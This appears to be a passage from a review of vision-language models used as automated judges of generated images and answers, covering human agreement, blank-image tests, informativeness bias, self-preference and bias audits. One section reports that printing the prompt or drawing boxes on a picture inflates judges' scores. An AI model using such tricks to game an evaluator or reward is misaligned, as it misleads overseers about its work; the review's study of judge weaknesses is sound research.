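Hayes and colleagues describe their judge as close to human performance on counting and long text. All the pictures of these two types were failures, so the result shows only that the judge catches failures, not how often it wrongly rejects correct pictures. A judge that always answered "failure" would have agreed with people 100% of the time. The researchers also had simpler counting prompts, which would have tested the judge better because Flux got 65.5% of those with a single object right.

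VQAScore agreed with people most often on colours, at 84%. People marked 84% of the colour pictures as correct, so passing every picture would have produced the same agreement. On short text, where people marked 31% of the pictures as correct, VQAScore agreed with them less than 30% of the time.

The FineGRAIN judge disagreed with people on more than half of the pictures of surreal scenes. One of the prompts is for a tarantula in glasses taking a school exam. The template has the VLM describe any surreal or fantastical elements, but the user requested those elements, so listing them does not show whether the picture failed. Hayes and colleagues acknowledge that this type is less objective than the others.

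They also tried three VLMs in the second step. Molmo-72B agreed with people 76.5% of the time, InternVL3-78B 75.5% and Pixtral-124B 74.2%, and most of the differences were not significant. These figures are higher than the 67.4% above, perhaps because this comparison covered only 750 prompts per VLM, which is consistent with one picture per prompt. Agreement of 76.5% is a good result if the pictures came from Flux, where 49% were failures, but if they came from the weakest generator, always answering "failure" would have agreed with people 79% of the time.

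### Showing the judge the prompt

Hayes and colleagues found that, for certain types of failure, the VLM did worse when it also received the original prompt, because it became more likely to confirm that the picture matched it. VLMs often overlooked distorted bodies and sometimes explained them away as optical illusions.

One of their prompts asked for a person hitting a drum with sand on it. The sand should fly up, but only Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew it that way. VQAScore gave that picture 0.909 and gave two of the wrong ones higher scores, 0.967 and 0.954. All the objects in the prompt were present, which may have been enough for a VLM that had been given the expected content. CLIP, the similarity measure described earlier, gave the correct picture the lowest score of the five. The FineGRAIN judge passed only the correct picture, but this is a single example that the researchers chose.

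A question about the picture avoids this problem only if it does not give away the answer. "What color is the sheep?" meets this condition. The question for an upside-down party hat is whether the hat is inverted, which reveals what the picture should contain. The physics question is whether the picture shows the right result "based on the prompt", which refers the VLM to the prompt.

### The judges of the trained question-writers

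*Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* reports that Gemini 3 Flash, the judge for the question-writers in the last section, agreed with people 80% of the time on validity (2,000 samples) and 75% of the time on correctness (1,200 samples). The 75% may be the better result, even though it is lower. Five people on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk labeled each sample.

Gemini rated about 83% of the trained questioner's questions as valid. If people accepted the same share, always answering "valid" would give 83% agreement, more than Gemini achieved, and Gemini's kappa would be about 0.28. The verdicts on answers were split almost evenly between right and wrong, so 75% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.50. Both kappas are rough estimates, because the samples people labelled may have had a different mix. Still, Gemini was probably better at spotting wrong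 answers than invalid questions, the reverse of what the raw percentages suggest.

GPT-4o agreed with people in 88.12% of cases when it was confident and 61.14% when it was not, but Xu and colleagues do not say how many cases they compared. At the first rate, about one in eight of the labels accepted without human review may be wrong. The target's failure rate was only 13.4% at the start of training, so labelling errors could have been nearly as common as failures.

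### Narrow questions and whole pictures

Newer judges have agreed with people much more closely, especially on narrow questions. *GenOlympiad* (2026) has its judge answer specific questions about generated images. *MDMR-Bench* (2026), which tests image generation from several reference pictures, uses a checklist of yes-or-no items, and *InfoEdit* (2026) uses a rubric to judge edited infographics. By contrast, *Modality Maturity Index* (Patel, Hupkes and Strader, 2026) had people decide whether a whole image was a correct response to a request.

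| Test | Judge | What people and the judge assessed | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GenOlympiad* | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 365 questions about images | 95.3% |
| *InfoEdit* | Gemini 3.1 Pro | edits by two image models | 92.0% and 93.4% |
| *MDMR-Bench* | Gemini 3 Pro | 5,924 checklist items | 85.3% |
| Patel and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash | 415 whole images | 66.5% |

Gemini 3 Flash, the judge in the last row, graded each image against a list of written criteria, and Patel and colleagues counted an image as correct only if it met all of them. The people never saw the criteria and could accept an image that missed a minor one. But looser rules raised agreement only slightly, from 70.8% to 73.2% at best, over all 1,499 judgments of text, images, audio and video.

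Scott's pi for the images was only 0.28. Both percentage agreement and pi are useful, as the figures for other media show. Agreement was slightly higher on video than on audio (74.4% against 73.6%), but pi was much lower (0.31 against 0.45) because the video verdicts were more one-sided.

Patel and colleagues examined a few of the disagreements and found that some were mistakes by the judge, while others came from criteria that did not allow for a different but acceptable answer. When Gemini passed something that people rejected, it was most often an edit of an existing image or video that did not stay faithful to the original. Gemini had also received the original, so missing information can't explain this. An image model from the same Gemini family had drawn the pictures, and the researchers could not rule out that the judge favoured them.

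Combining narrow verdicts into an overall one also lowers agreement. If its errors are independent, a judge that is right on 95% of individual questions will get five in a row right 77% of the time. In *KnowVis* (2026), a test of whether generated pictures reflect knowledge of the world, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's agreement with people had a kappa of 0.82 on single checklist questions and 0.76 on overall pass-or-fail verdicts.

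### Details that judges miss

Even narrow questions are hard if the answer depends on a small detail. For 117 of its questions, GenOlympiad uses an extra step that grounds the answer in evidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with people 68.4% of the time without that step and 91.5% of the time with it.

*FailBench* (2026) found a similar difficulty in 2,197 recorded robot attempts at tasks. The best of 13 automatic judges had a balanced accuracy of 0.77. Judges did much better when large movements of an object showed the outcome, but performed at around chance when the outcome depended on fine physical contact, such as whether a gripper was holding something. Cropping the image to the relevant part improved the best judge by only 2.3 percentage points. Models built to detect robot failures did worse than general VLMs.

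Automated judges also still have difficulty assessing text inside images. *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* (2026) compared Gemini 3 Flash's scores with people's on 500 pairs of prompts and images. The rank correlation was 0.87, where 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order. Agreement was closest on prompts about objects, where most errors were missing features, and weaker on prompts where individual letters and layout mattered. That weaker agreement is another reason to doubt that the older FineGRAIN judge was close to human performance on long text.

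### When the answer is in the text

Judges tend to do better when they can find the answer in a text. In *EnterpriseClawBench*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on office tasks and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score the files they produced. It scored some files from their text and others, such as slides and web pages, from screenshots. The rank correlation between its scores and people's was 0.790 on 24 text items and −0.259 on 24 visual items.

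With only 24 items, the true visual correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.2, which is too uncertain to show that Claude reverses people's preferences. Even the top of that range is far below the result for text. Claude also scored the visual items lower than people did, averaging 0.49 against their 0.67. These items were office documents, and judging their accuracy and usefulness from screenshots is different from checking whether a picture contains six forks.

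*What Users Leave Unsaid* (Choi, Son and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5-Mini to judge answers to Korean users' questions about photographs. The judge compared each answer with a written checklist, so it did not need to interpret the photograph. For a photograph of a sea creature, the checklist asked whether the answer gave the right species name and made clear that the animal was a snail and not a worm. The paper reports a correlation of 0.82 with people on 250 answers. However, the people rated how appropriate GPT-5-Mini's judgments were instead of scoring the answers independently. The sample also had equal numbers of answers from each part of the scale, and such a wide spread tends to raise a correlation.

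*MMPCBench* (2026) is better evidence because it compares judges with people and people with one another. It tests whether models notice flaws in the material they receive, and GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 score the written replies. In two of its three parts, the judges' combined verdict agreed with the human majority about as well as people agreed with one another. The kappa values were 0.77 and 0.71 for the judges, and 0.79 and 0.75 for the people.

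A written answer can still contain claims that can only be checked against the image. In *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026), GPT-4o scored 120 descriptions of scientific figures. It flagged missing information, such as an undescribed axis, more often than people did. But it flagged only 7% of the descriptions in which people found invented content, because it accepted inventions that sounded plausible.

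### When people disagree

Disagreement between people limits how well any judge can appear to do. If a single human labeller makes a mistake on 10% of the images, even a perfect judge will agree with that person only 90% of the time. Collecting several labels per image reduces such mistakes, but it does not help much when the question is vague. In *TerraVis* (2026), three people judged whether anything in each generated image was inconsistent with the real world. Their agreement, on a chance-corrected measure called Gwet's AC1, was about 0.60 on one set of prompts and 0.56 on another.

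The answer key can be doubtful too. *VisionQ* (2026) asks judges to compare the results of several computer vision methods on a stated criterion and pick one. Of 21 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 68.6%, and Grok-4.20 scored lowest, at 39.8%, where chance was 32.2%. Two people also answered 107 of the questions. They agreed with each other on 62, but on 15 of those their shared answer differed from the key. Some of the judges' apparent errors may therefore be errors in the key. But even on the 47 questions where both people agreed with the key, Gemini chose differently about one time in five.

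*Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026) compared model judges with people at deciding which of two images expressed a value more strongly, or whether they were about the same. Individual people agreed with one another only 54% of the time, a kappa of 0.30. The best judge, a Gemini model, also had a kappa of 0.30 with the human majority, and the other two judges had kappas of 0.12 to 0.14.

Most of the disagreement came from ties. A majority of people called 30 of the 60 pairs about the same, while a majority of judges did so for only 5. In the 30 pairs where people did prefer one image, the judges chose the same one 22 times. These judges might therefore be useful for finding which of two pictures is worse, but not reliable for deciding whether the difference matters. The study's own scoring system does not have to make that judgment because it records only whether a value is present. Its kappa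 with human reviewers on that task was 0.65.

### Agreement among judges

In the same study, the judges agreed poorly with people but agreed with one another 74% of the time, considerably more often than people agreed among themselves. Zhong and colleagues found an even larger gap between models' agreement with each other and their agreement with people. On 1,428 visual items, scores from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a rank correlation of 0.866, although Claude's scores had no clear relation to people's in the smaller human check. Two models can make the same mistakes, so a second model can't replace human labels. GenOlympiad's three judges agreed with one another more than 96% of the time, but their 95.3% agreement with people is a better reason to trust them.

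A judge can also give different verdicts when rerun on the same outputs. When KnowVis reran Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with the same settings, its kappa on single questions fell from 0.82 to 0.74, about the same as the kappas of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The first run may have been unusually good, and reporting it alone would have made Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview look better than the other two. InfoEdit found much steadier results, with Gemini 3.1 Pro's agreement with people varying by less than one percentage point over five runs on 800 edits from each image model.

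Some studies compare only the final ranking of the models under test, which is an easier standard. In the study of scientific figures, GPT-4o ranked four models in nearly the same order as people did, with a correlation of 0.80. With four models, that means one neighbouring pair was swapped, and a random order would do at least as well one time in six. The same judge missed 93% of the descriptions with invented content. A judge that ranks models well can therefore still be a poor source of rewards in a search for failures, which relies on individual verdicts.

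## What judges do when the image is removed or changed

If most well-written answers are also correct, a judge that rewards good writing will often agree with people while barely using the image. To find out what a judge relies on, researchers change only one part of its input and check whether the score responds as it should.

### Replacing the image with a black one

*MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) tested 26 VLMs in this way. The judge receives a question, an image and a written answer, and scores the answer from 1 to 10. The test uses 1,804 samples, about 200 for each of nine alterations.

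Five of the nine alterations should lower the score because they remove or contradict something the judge needs. They replace the image with a black one, delete the question, do both, swap in an unrelated question, or swap in an unrelated image. The other four should leave the score unchanged. They add a caption to the question, add an irrelevant image to a question that needs none, change the look of the image, or print words from the question on it.

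For the first five, let *y* be the original score and *ŷ* the score after the alteration. The bias deviation is the average of

max( *y* − *ŷ*, 0 ) / ( *y* − 1 )

over all samples with an original score above 1. If an answer scores 9 with the real image and 7 with a black one, the score has fallen by 2 out of a possible 8, which gives 2/8 = 0.25. Despite the name, a high value is good. A judge that always drops to the lowest score gets 1, and a judge that never reacts gets 0.

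| Judge | Black image | Wrong image | Black image and no question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.912 | 0.955 | 0.988 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 0.680 | 0.959 | 0.917 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-Thinking | 0.293 | 0.476 | 0.806 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.192 | 0.296 | 0.200 |
| Average of all judges | 0.287 | 0.516 | 0.547 |

GPT-5.1's result of 0.192 means that it would lower a 9 to about 7.5 when the image is removed. Complete collapse is a harsh standard, since a judge without evidence might reasonably choose a middling score, and a fall from 9 to 5 counts as only 0.5. But most judges did not reach even 0.5. In one sample, the answer was a calculation with numbers that appeared only in the image. The judge verified the arithmetic and gave a high score without checking where the numbers came from.

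General ability does not predict these results well. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 0.276, and LLaVA-Critic-72B, the largest judge trained specifically for grading, scored only 0.147. Models usually scored higher when they reasoned before answering. Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 0.539 to 0.680, but the reasoning version of the small Qwen3-VL-8B scored lower than the standard one.

### The wrong image and the wrong question

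When Lee and colleagues swapped in an unrelated question, the average deviation was 0.976, and no judge was below 0.86. With an unrelated image, the average was only 0.516. A judge can spot an unrelated question by comparing two texts, but spotting an unrelated image requires comparing a text with a picture. Most of these judges are evidently much better at comparing texts.

Some judges identified the image as wrong but graded the answer anyway. In one case, the question was whether a sum of figures in a scanned financial report matched the stated budget, and the researchers replaced the report with a picture of elephants. The judge correctly described the picture as unrelated in its feedback, but wrote that this did not affect the task and graded the answer on whether its own numbers added up.

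### Changes that should not matter

The stability tests use a different formula. If *S* is the highest possible score, the measure, called bias conformity, is the average of

1 − |*y* − *ŷ*| / max( *y* − 1, *S* − *y* ).

A change from 9 to 7 now gives 0.75, and no change gives 1. The averages were 0.856 with an added caption, 0.905 with an irrelevant image, 0.835 with an altered look and 0.874 with printed words.

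Much of the apparent mild instability in these figures may be ordinary variation between runs. Lee and colleagues ran each test three times and report a variance of 0.6 between runs for Gemini-3-Pro. If that variance applies to each sample's score and the differences are roughly normal, two runs on the same input differ by almost 0.9 points on average. For an answer that first scored 9, this alone would lower stability to about 0.89, the same as Gemini's result on images with an altered look. By contrast, LLaVA-Critic-7B had a variance of 0.0 between runs, so its 0.824 with an added caption must be a real effect of the caption.

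Some of the alterations can also change whether an answer is correct. Each altered image has a geometric change, such as mirroring or turning the picture upside down. Mirroring swaps left and right, so a judge could be right to change its score for an answer about where something stands.

### Whether anyone could judge such cases

A judge that must score an answer about a picture without seeing the picture may choose a number more or less arbitrarily. Lee and colleagues therefore repeated the tests with three judges and let them answer "N/A". They report that abstentions were limited (17% for GPT-5 mini, 26% for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking and 7% for LLaVA-Critic-7B) and that the overall results changed little.

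Those averages include the four stability tests, where there was almost never a reason to abstain, so the individual tests are more informative. GPT-5 mini abstained on 9% of samples with the black image alone and on 87% when the question was missing too. Lee and colleagues excluded abstentions from the score, which removes the cases a judge handled best. The table below instead counts each abstention as a full reduction.

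| Judge | Black image, number required | Black image, "N/A" allowed | No image or question, number required | No image or question, "N/A" allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.96 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.39 |

The objection is largely right about the most extreme test, because two of the three judges marked the task as impossible when they had that option. It does not explain the black-image result, since these judges could have abstained there and mostly graded the answer anyway. A pipeline should still let judges abstain, since this takes no extra effort and catches at least some cases in which an image failed to load.

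Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, raise a different objection, about subtler changes. If a researcher edits a chart so that a false statement about it becomes true, and the judge's verdict stays the same, the judge may have ignored the chart, or it may have used the chart but missed the edit. To distinguish these cases, they also gave judges the unedited image with two explanations, one correct and one with a planted visual error, and checked whether the correct one scored higher. A judge that ignored the image would get at most 0.5 on this second test. On 22 science questions, Llama-3.2-Vision scored 0.00 on the edit test, as a judge that ignored the image would, but it rated the correct explanation higher every time. Averaged over four datasets, GPT-4o scored 0.43 on the edit test and 0.65 on the second test, and the newer Gemini-3.5-Flash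 scored 0.70 and 0.87.

A judge may miss a fault because it ignores the detail or because it can't see it. The second explanation doesn't apply to a black image or a herd of elephants, which any working judge can see. In either case the fault goes unreported, but prompting the judge to look harder won't help if it can't make out the detail.

### Preferring the more informative answer

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* by Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) examines what judges rely on instead of the image. The judges choose the better of two written answers to a question about an image, and are scored on how often they agree with human choices. GPT-4o agreed with people on 66.45% of pairs with the image and 65.46% without it. On a harder benchmark, the image raised agreement by 3.2 percentage points. LLaVA-1.6-34B did slightly better on the first benchmark without the image.

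Zou and colleagues attribute this to informativeness, which they define as how far an answer goes beyond a minimal reply by adding explanations, facts or examples. In one example, the question was about the name of a park. One answer was that the image does not show the name, and the other gave a name supposedly carved on a bench. The judge chose the second, although the same model, when given the question directly, correctly answered that the name was not visible. The researchers give several examples of such contradictions but do not report how often they occur.

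To measure the effect, they had GPT-4o decide which answer in each pair was more informative, without seeing the image and with instructions to ignore accuracy. It matched human decisions about informativeness 91% to 94% of the time. They then split the pairs into a group where people had preferred the more informative answer and a group where people had preferred the less informative one. As a judge, GPT-4o was right on 85.3% of the first group and 26.3% of the second. The difference, 59 percentage points, is its informativeness bias.

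People preferred the more informative answer in the first group, which made up 68% of the benchmark, so a rule that always picked that answer would have agreed with people more often than GPT-4o did. If the two groups were the same size, GPT-4o's accuracy would be about 56%.

The split assumes that people chose a less informative answer because the other one was wrong. Some may have preferred a short reply, and a judge that disagreed with them would not have made a factual mistake. But the image mattered more in the second group, and removing it increased the bias by up to 18.6 points across the models tested. This fits the explanation that accuracy often decides those cases. It also means the judges made some use of the image, which is hard to see from the one-point difference in overall accuracy.

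### Why length does not explain it

Informative answers tend to be longer, and judges of text are known to prefer long answers. GPT-4o's accuracy was 32.9 points higher when people preferred the longer answer, a much smaller gap than the 59 points for informativeness. Zou and colleagues then had GPT-4o pad the shorter answer in each pair with repetition that added no information, and kept only pairs whose lengths were within five words of each other. GPT-4o's informativeness bias fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points. For three other judges, the remaining bias was between 34 and 40 points.

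Length therefore explains part of the effect, but most of it remains when the lengths match. However, the padding made answers repetitive, and the padded answer was usually the less informative one, so a judge could have rejected it for being repetitive. Shortening the longer answer instead would help to rule this out, if it could be done without losing information.

### BIRCH, or correcting the answers first

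Since the judges could often answer the question themselves, one remedy is to have them write their own answer first and compare both candidate answers with it. This helped when the informative answer was wrong, but it lowered accuracy overall. The judge's own answer left out many details, and the judge then rejected candidates for mentioning them, even when the details were correct.

Zou and colleagues propose a procedure called BIRCH, which starts from the candidates instead:

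1. The judge checks each answer against the image and corrects it. If an answer mentions a "Boeing 747" and the image does not show the model, the corrected version says "a commercial airliner" and explains that the exact model is unclear.
2. It merges the corrected answers into one reference text. Every detail in the candidates now appears there in a confirmed or corrected form.
3. It compares the original answers with the reference and picks the better one.

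| GPT-4o as judge | All pairs | More informative answer preferred by people | Less informative answer preferred by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 66.5% | 85.3% | 26.3% |
| Own answer as reference | 65.1% | 80.7% | 31.8% |
| BIRCH | 75.8% | 90.1% | 45.3% |

Accuracy rose for all eight judges tested, by about 2.6 to 9.8 percentage points. The procedure needs one more call to the model, which roughly doubled the time per pair in a test with a small model. Weak judges gained least because they made poor corrections. Even a strong judge can leave a mistake in the reference. In one failure, "5.2 million" survived the correction step when the correct figure was 5,200 million. GPT-4o also remained below 50% on the last group, which is still worse than random guessing.

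### From written answers to generated pictures

These experiments apply most directly to pipelines whose target writes answers. Jain and colleagues trained their question-writer on the verdicts of a Qwen3-VL-30B thinking model. When a model of that type received the wrong image, it lowered its scores by less than half of the possible amount. Their verifier always had the right image, so this result does not give its error rate, but it suggests that the verifier would pass some wrong answers because they read well. The question-writer would then not receive rewards it should have received.

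In Sagar and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o scored generated pictures rather than text, so a preference for informative writing could not have affected its scores. Evidence about how it judges such pictures has to come from tests on generated images.

### Planted errors

*Seeing Isn't Believing* (Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of judging with over 4,000 planted errors. The researchers started from good answers and good pictures, had Gemini models introduce one mistake into each, and had people confirm that it deserved a lower score. In a picture, the mistake might be a blue car instead of a red one, a shadow that points towards the light, or "COFEEE" on a shop sign. The judges were Gemini-3.1-Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5. The researchers kept the edits that turned out to be harmless as a separate test.

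The judges either scored one output at a time or compared the faulty output with the original. Some prompts also listed aspects to grade separately. It counted as a miss if a judge gave both outputs the same score or, when comparing them, did not choose the original. The ranges cover the four judges.

| Task | Errors missed in written answers | Errors missed in pictures | Harmless picture edits that changed the result |
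|---|---|---|---|
| Score one output | 32–44% | 46–55% | 32–45% |
| Score it on listed aspects | 25–33% | 33–47% | 40–57% |
| Compare it with the original | 13–23% | 32–36% | 65–80% |
| Compare them on listed aspects | 12–16% | 18–26% | 81–89% |

Judges missed more errors in pictures than in written answers under every method. Violations of physics and common sense were the hardest to catch, and clashes of style or unfinished areas were the easiest.

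Khan and colleagues recommend comparisons on listed aspects as the most reliable method, but the last column weakens that advice. When judges scored single pictures with the plain prompt, errors changed the score an average of 10.5 percentage points more often than harmless edits did. With listed aspects, both errors and harmless edits changed the score more often, but the average gap was still 10.5 points, so the longer prompt didn't make the judges better at telling the two apart. In comparisons, harmless edits affected the verdict more often than errors did. The judges may have detected traces of editing, or picked a winner when they should have declared a tie.

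These percentages don't show whether the scores rose or fell. A harmless edit might have raised a score as often as it lowered it, whereas a real error would mostly lower it, so the judges may distinguish the two better than the gap suggests. Reporting the average size and direction of the changes would settle this. In any case, testers searching for failures rarely have a flawless version of the same picture for comparison, so they usually have to rely on the weaker single-score methods.

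More reasoning did not reliably help the judges. For single pictures scored on listed aspects, a medium amount worked better than a high one. In their explanations, the judges sometimes described an error but did not lower the score for it. When another model searched Gemini's explanations for such cases, it found only a few more errors.

### Marks that raise the score

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, looked for changes that raise a picture's score without making it match its prompt better. They generated 500 pictures with DALL·E 3, many from altered prompts so that the pictures would match the original prompts poorly. They then brightened the pictures, changed the contrast, added black borders, drew boxes around objects, smoothed faces or printed text on the image. The text was a keyword, the words "Reference Image" or the entire prompt.

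Printing the prompt in the image had the most consistent effect, raising the average score for every judge and every kind of scene. On indoor scenes, GPT-4o's average rose from 1.14 to 1.64 and GPT-4.1's from 1.78 to 1.89. The average for LLaVA-1.5-13B, a small open model, more than doubled, from 1.11 to 2.30. Text substituted for visual evidence in these scores, and the same could happen by accident when a generator writes part of the prompt into a picture, for instance on a sign.

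Boxes around objects raised GPT-4o's indoor average even further, to 2.05. This may not be a fault, because human raters gave the indoor scenes an average of 2.48, and a box might help a judge find an object it had overlooked. It is hard to tell whether the boxes inflated the scores or corrected them without comparing individual scores with the human ones.

The other effects are less certain. Hwang and colleagues count a manipulation as successful if it raises the average score for a type of scene by any amount. By that standard, GPT-4o was fooled in 23 of 34 combinations of scene type and manipulation, when chance would produce about 17. Many of the increases for brightness and contrast were only a few per cent.

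### Favouring their own output

A judge may also be biased toward particular models. Gemini may give its own captions high scores because it favors them or because they are good. To separate bias from quality, *Beyond the Surface* (2025), a study of text-only judges, subtracts a trusted reference judgment from the score a model gives its own answer.

In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) compared each judge's scores with those of other judges. Twelve VLMs each captioned 4,500 images, and every model scored every caption, once with human-written captions for reference and once without, giving about 1.3 million scores. The researchers first rescaled each judge's scores to make strict and generous judges comparable. For each captioning model, they then measured how many standard deviations each judge's rating lay from the average. A positive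 number for a model's rating of itself means that it scored its own captions higher than the judges did on average.

All 12 numbers were positive, with and without the reference captions. If no judge had favoured itself and the numbers were independent, the chance of this would be about 1 in 4,000. With reference captions, the numbers were 0.55 for GPT-4o, 2.64 for Gemini-2.5-Pro and 3.02 for InternVL2.5-8B. In one example, Gemini gave full marks to its own caption, which described a pile of wood as beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who was not there.

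The evidence that the bias exists is therefore strong, but these numbers do not measure its size in points. With 12 judges, the highest possible value is about 3.3, and even a small difference in points can bring a judge close to it if the other 11 agree closely. Models built on Qwen also tended to favour one another. This is a reason for caution about pipelines in which one Qwen model judges another, although the study covered only captions, not answers to questions or generated pictures.

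Averaging several judges with suitable weights reduced self-preference, to 0.15 for a combination of five models. This combination matched human ratings about as well as GPT-4o alone on one dataset (a rank correlation of 0.564 against 0.561) and slightly less well on another (0.590 against 0.615), but it requires running five judges on every output.

### What changes to the prompt achieved

The easiest remedy is a better prompt, and Lee and colleagues tried three. One described what each score from 1 to 10 means, and it made little difference. Another told the judge to check the question, the image and the answer. The last told the judge to set out criteria, inspect each input separately and then decide, in that order. The figures below are averages across all nine tests.

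| Judge | Original prompt | Meaning of scores | Check every input | Fixed sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.612 | 0.609 | 0.644 | 0.645 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 0.660 | 0.674 | 0.694 | 0.726 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 0.647 | 0.631 | 0.600 | 0.653 |

Some individual results changed more than the averages, in both directions. The fixed sequence raised GPT-5 mini's black-image result from 0.111 to 0.372 and its wrong-image result from 0.183 to 0.399, but its result for reacting to an unrelated question fell from a nearly perfect 0.995 to 0.852. LLaVA-Critic's black-image result rose from 0.238 to 0.453, while its stability when words were printed on the image fell from 0.864 to 0.735.

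Warnings helped even less against visual tricks. When Hwang and colleagues told GPT-4.1-mini to ignore superficial changes to the picture, black borders still raised the average score it gave by 10.1%, compared with 10.4% without the warning. The increase was 7.4% when the model was asked to reason step by step, but only because that prompt raised all the scores. In points, the increase was 0.14 with the standard prompt and 0.13 with each of the other two.

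The choice of judge made a bigger difference than any of these prompts. GPT-5 mini's best black-image result was 0.372, far below the 0.912 that Gemini-3-Pro achieved with the original prompt.

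## Audits of social bias that rely on models to name and recognise it

A prompt for "a doctor" doesn't specify gender, age or race, so the image generator fills them in. Because bias in these details shows only in proportions, auditors generate many pictures and label the people in them. Older audits did this for a fixed list of categories. Since 2023, researchers have also used language models to suggest which biases to look for and VLMs to label the pictures.

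### OpenBias

*OpenBias* (2024) describes an early pipeline of this kind.

1. The language model Llama reads a caption and lists biases that might appear in pictures of it, each with possible classes and a question. For "A picture of a doctor", the bias might be gender, the classes "male" and "female", and the question "What is the gender of the doctor?"
2. Software merges biases that share at least 75% of their classes and drops any that Llama proposed for fewer than 30 captions.
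3. The generator draws ten pictures for each of 100 captions per bias.
4. LLaVA-1.5-13B, a VLM, answers the question for each picture. It can also answer "unknown".
5. Software discards the "unknown" answers and scores how uneven the rest are.

The score is

*B* = 1 − *H* / log<sub>2</sub> *K*,

where *K* is the number of classes and *H* is the entropy in bits, the measure of spread used earlier for a tester's choices. *B* is 0 for an even split and 1 if every picture gets the same label. A split of 60 men to 40 women scores 0.03, and 90 to 10 scores 0.53. The score is the same if the 90 are women, so a report also has to name the larger group.

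To check the *OpenBias* pipeline, the researchers asked 55 people to pick the most common class in sets of pictures, and the answers matched the pipeline's 67% of the time. They also compared the pipeline's gender results for 36 professions with those of an earlier study, on a scale from 0 (an even split) to 1 (one gender only). The average difference was 0.20, which *OpenBias* calls high alignment. But most of the earlier values were high, and guessing 0.8 for every profession would have given an average difference of only 0.26. For doctors, the pipeline found 0.23 and the earlier study 0.78, which correspond to splits of about 62 to 38 and 89 to 11. The two studies apparently used different pictures, so the judge may not explain the whole gap.

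### TIBET

Chinchure, Shukla and colleagues (2023), in *TIBET*, measure bias by changing the prompt. GPT-3 reads a prompt such as "a philosopher", names possible biases and writes counterfactual prompts, such as one for a female philosopher. The generator draws 48 pictures for each prompt, and the VLM MiniGPT-v2 answers questions about them. Software then counts the concepts in the answers and compares the original set with each counterfactual set:

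overlap = Σ min( *w*<sub>i</sub>, *w*′<sub>i</sub> ) / Σ max( *w*<sub>i</sub>, *w*′<sub>i</sub> ),

where *w*<sub>i</sub> and *w*′<sub>i</sub> are the counts of concept *i* in the two sets.

Suppose the original prompt gives 40 men and 8 women, the male version gives 48 men, and the female version gives 48 women. If "man" and "woman" are the only concepts, the original set's overlap is 40/56, or 0.71, with the male set and 8/88, or 0.09, with the female set. The bias score is the average distance of these two values from their mean, rescaled so that the most uneven possible result gives 1. In this example, the score is 0.62.

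In a test with 100 prompts, people picked the relevant biases from a list of ten per prompt, some named by GPT-3 and the rest sampled at random. They agreed with 90% of the biases GPT-3 had named. GPT-3 had named 87% of the societal biases they considered relevant, but only 54% of all relevant biases, including harmless ones. Its true coverage may be lower, because a relevant bias missing from the list could not count as an omission.

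### Three audits from 2026

More recent audits are much larger and leave less of the choice of categories to a language model. For *BiasIG*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) drew up their own lists of occupations, personal characteristics and social relations. *ContextBias* (Kolli, Emami and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the typical picture of a worker changes when the prompt moves that person to an unrelated place. For *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) started from stereotypes that people had written for two datasets used to test language models.

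| Audit | Prompts | Pictures | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | 47,040 | 376,320 per generator | InternVL, fine-tuned on labelled faces |
| Kolli and colleagues | 1,656 | 66,240 from four generators | GPT-5-mini |
| Dai and colleagues | 5,493 | 16,479 in the main test | Qwen3-VL and GPT-5.4 |

Luo and colleagues score each generator by the cosine similarity between the measured proportions and population or employment statistics, rescaled in a way that hides large skews. A generator that draws only men when half of the people should be women still scores 85 out of 100. The eight generators scored between 82 and 89 overall. The raw proportions are more informative. For "an attractive person", the five generators with published figures drew young people at least 99% of the time and white people at least 79% of the time.

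Kolli and colleagues use the same entropy score as OpenBias, but calculate it both for all pictures pooled together and for each occupation separately. If a generator draws every nurse as a woman and every mechanic as a man, in equal numbers, the pooled pictures score 0 for gender, while each occupation scores 1. When the researchers moved workers to unrelated settings, the average score over all attributes rose from 0.452 to 0.499 for the pooled pictures, but fell from 0.724 to 0.694 for separate occupations. They conclude that unusual settings move different occupations towards a shared default rather than strengthening each occupation's own stereotype.

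Dai and colleagues wrote three prompts for each scene. In one scene, the neutral prompt asks for a mover helping with relocation, and the other two ask for a man or a woman doing the same job. Qwen3-VL labelled 52.5% of the pictures from neutral prompts as showing the stereotype and 5.4% as showing its opposite. GPT-5.4's figures were 37.0% and 3.5%. The two judges gave opposite labels to only 0.8% of the pictures, so nearly all of their disagreement was about when to answer "neither". The direction of the bias is therefore much more certain than its size. The rates cover only the 1,831 scenes, out of 4,705, that the researchers kept because the neutral pictures leaned towards the stereotype, so they do not describe ordinary prompts.

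### What a labelling error does to a ratio

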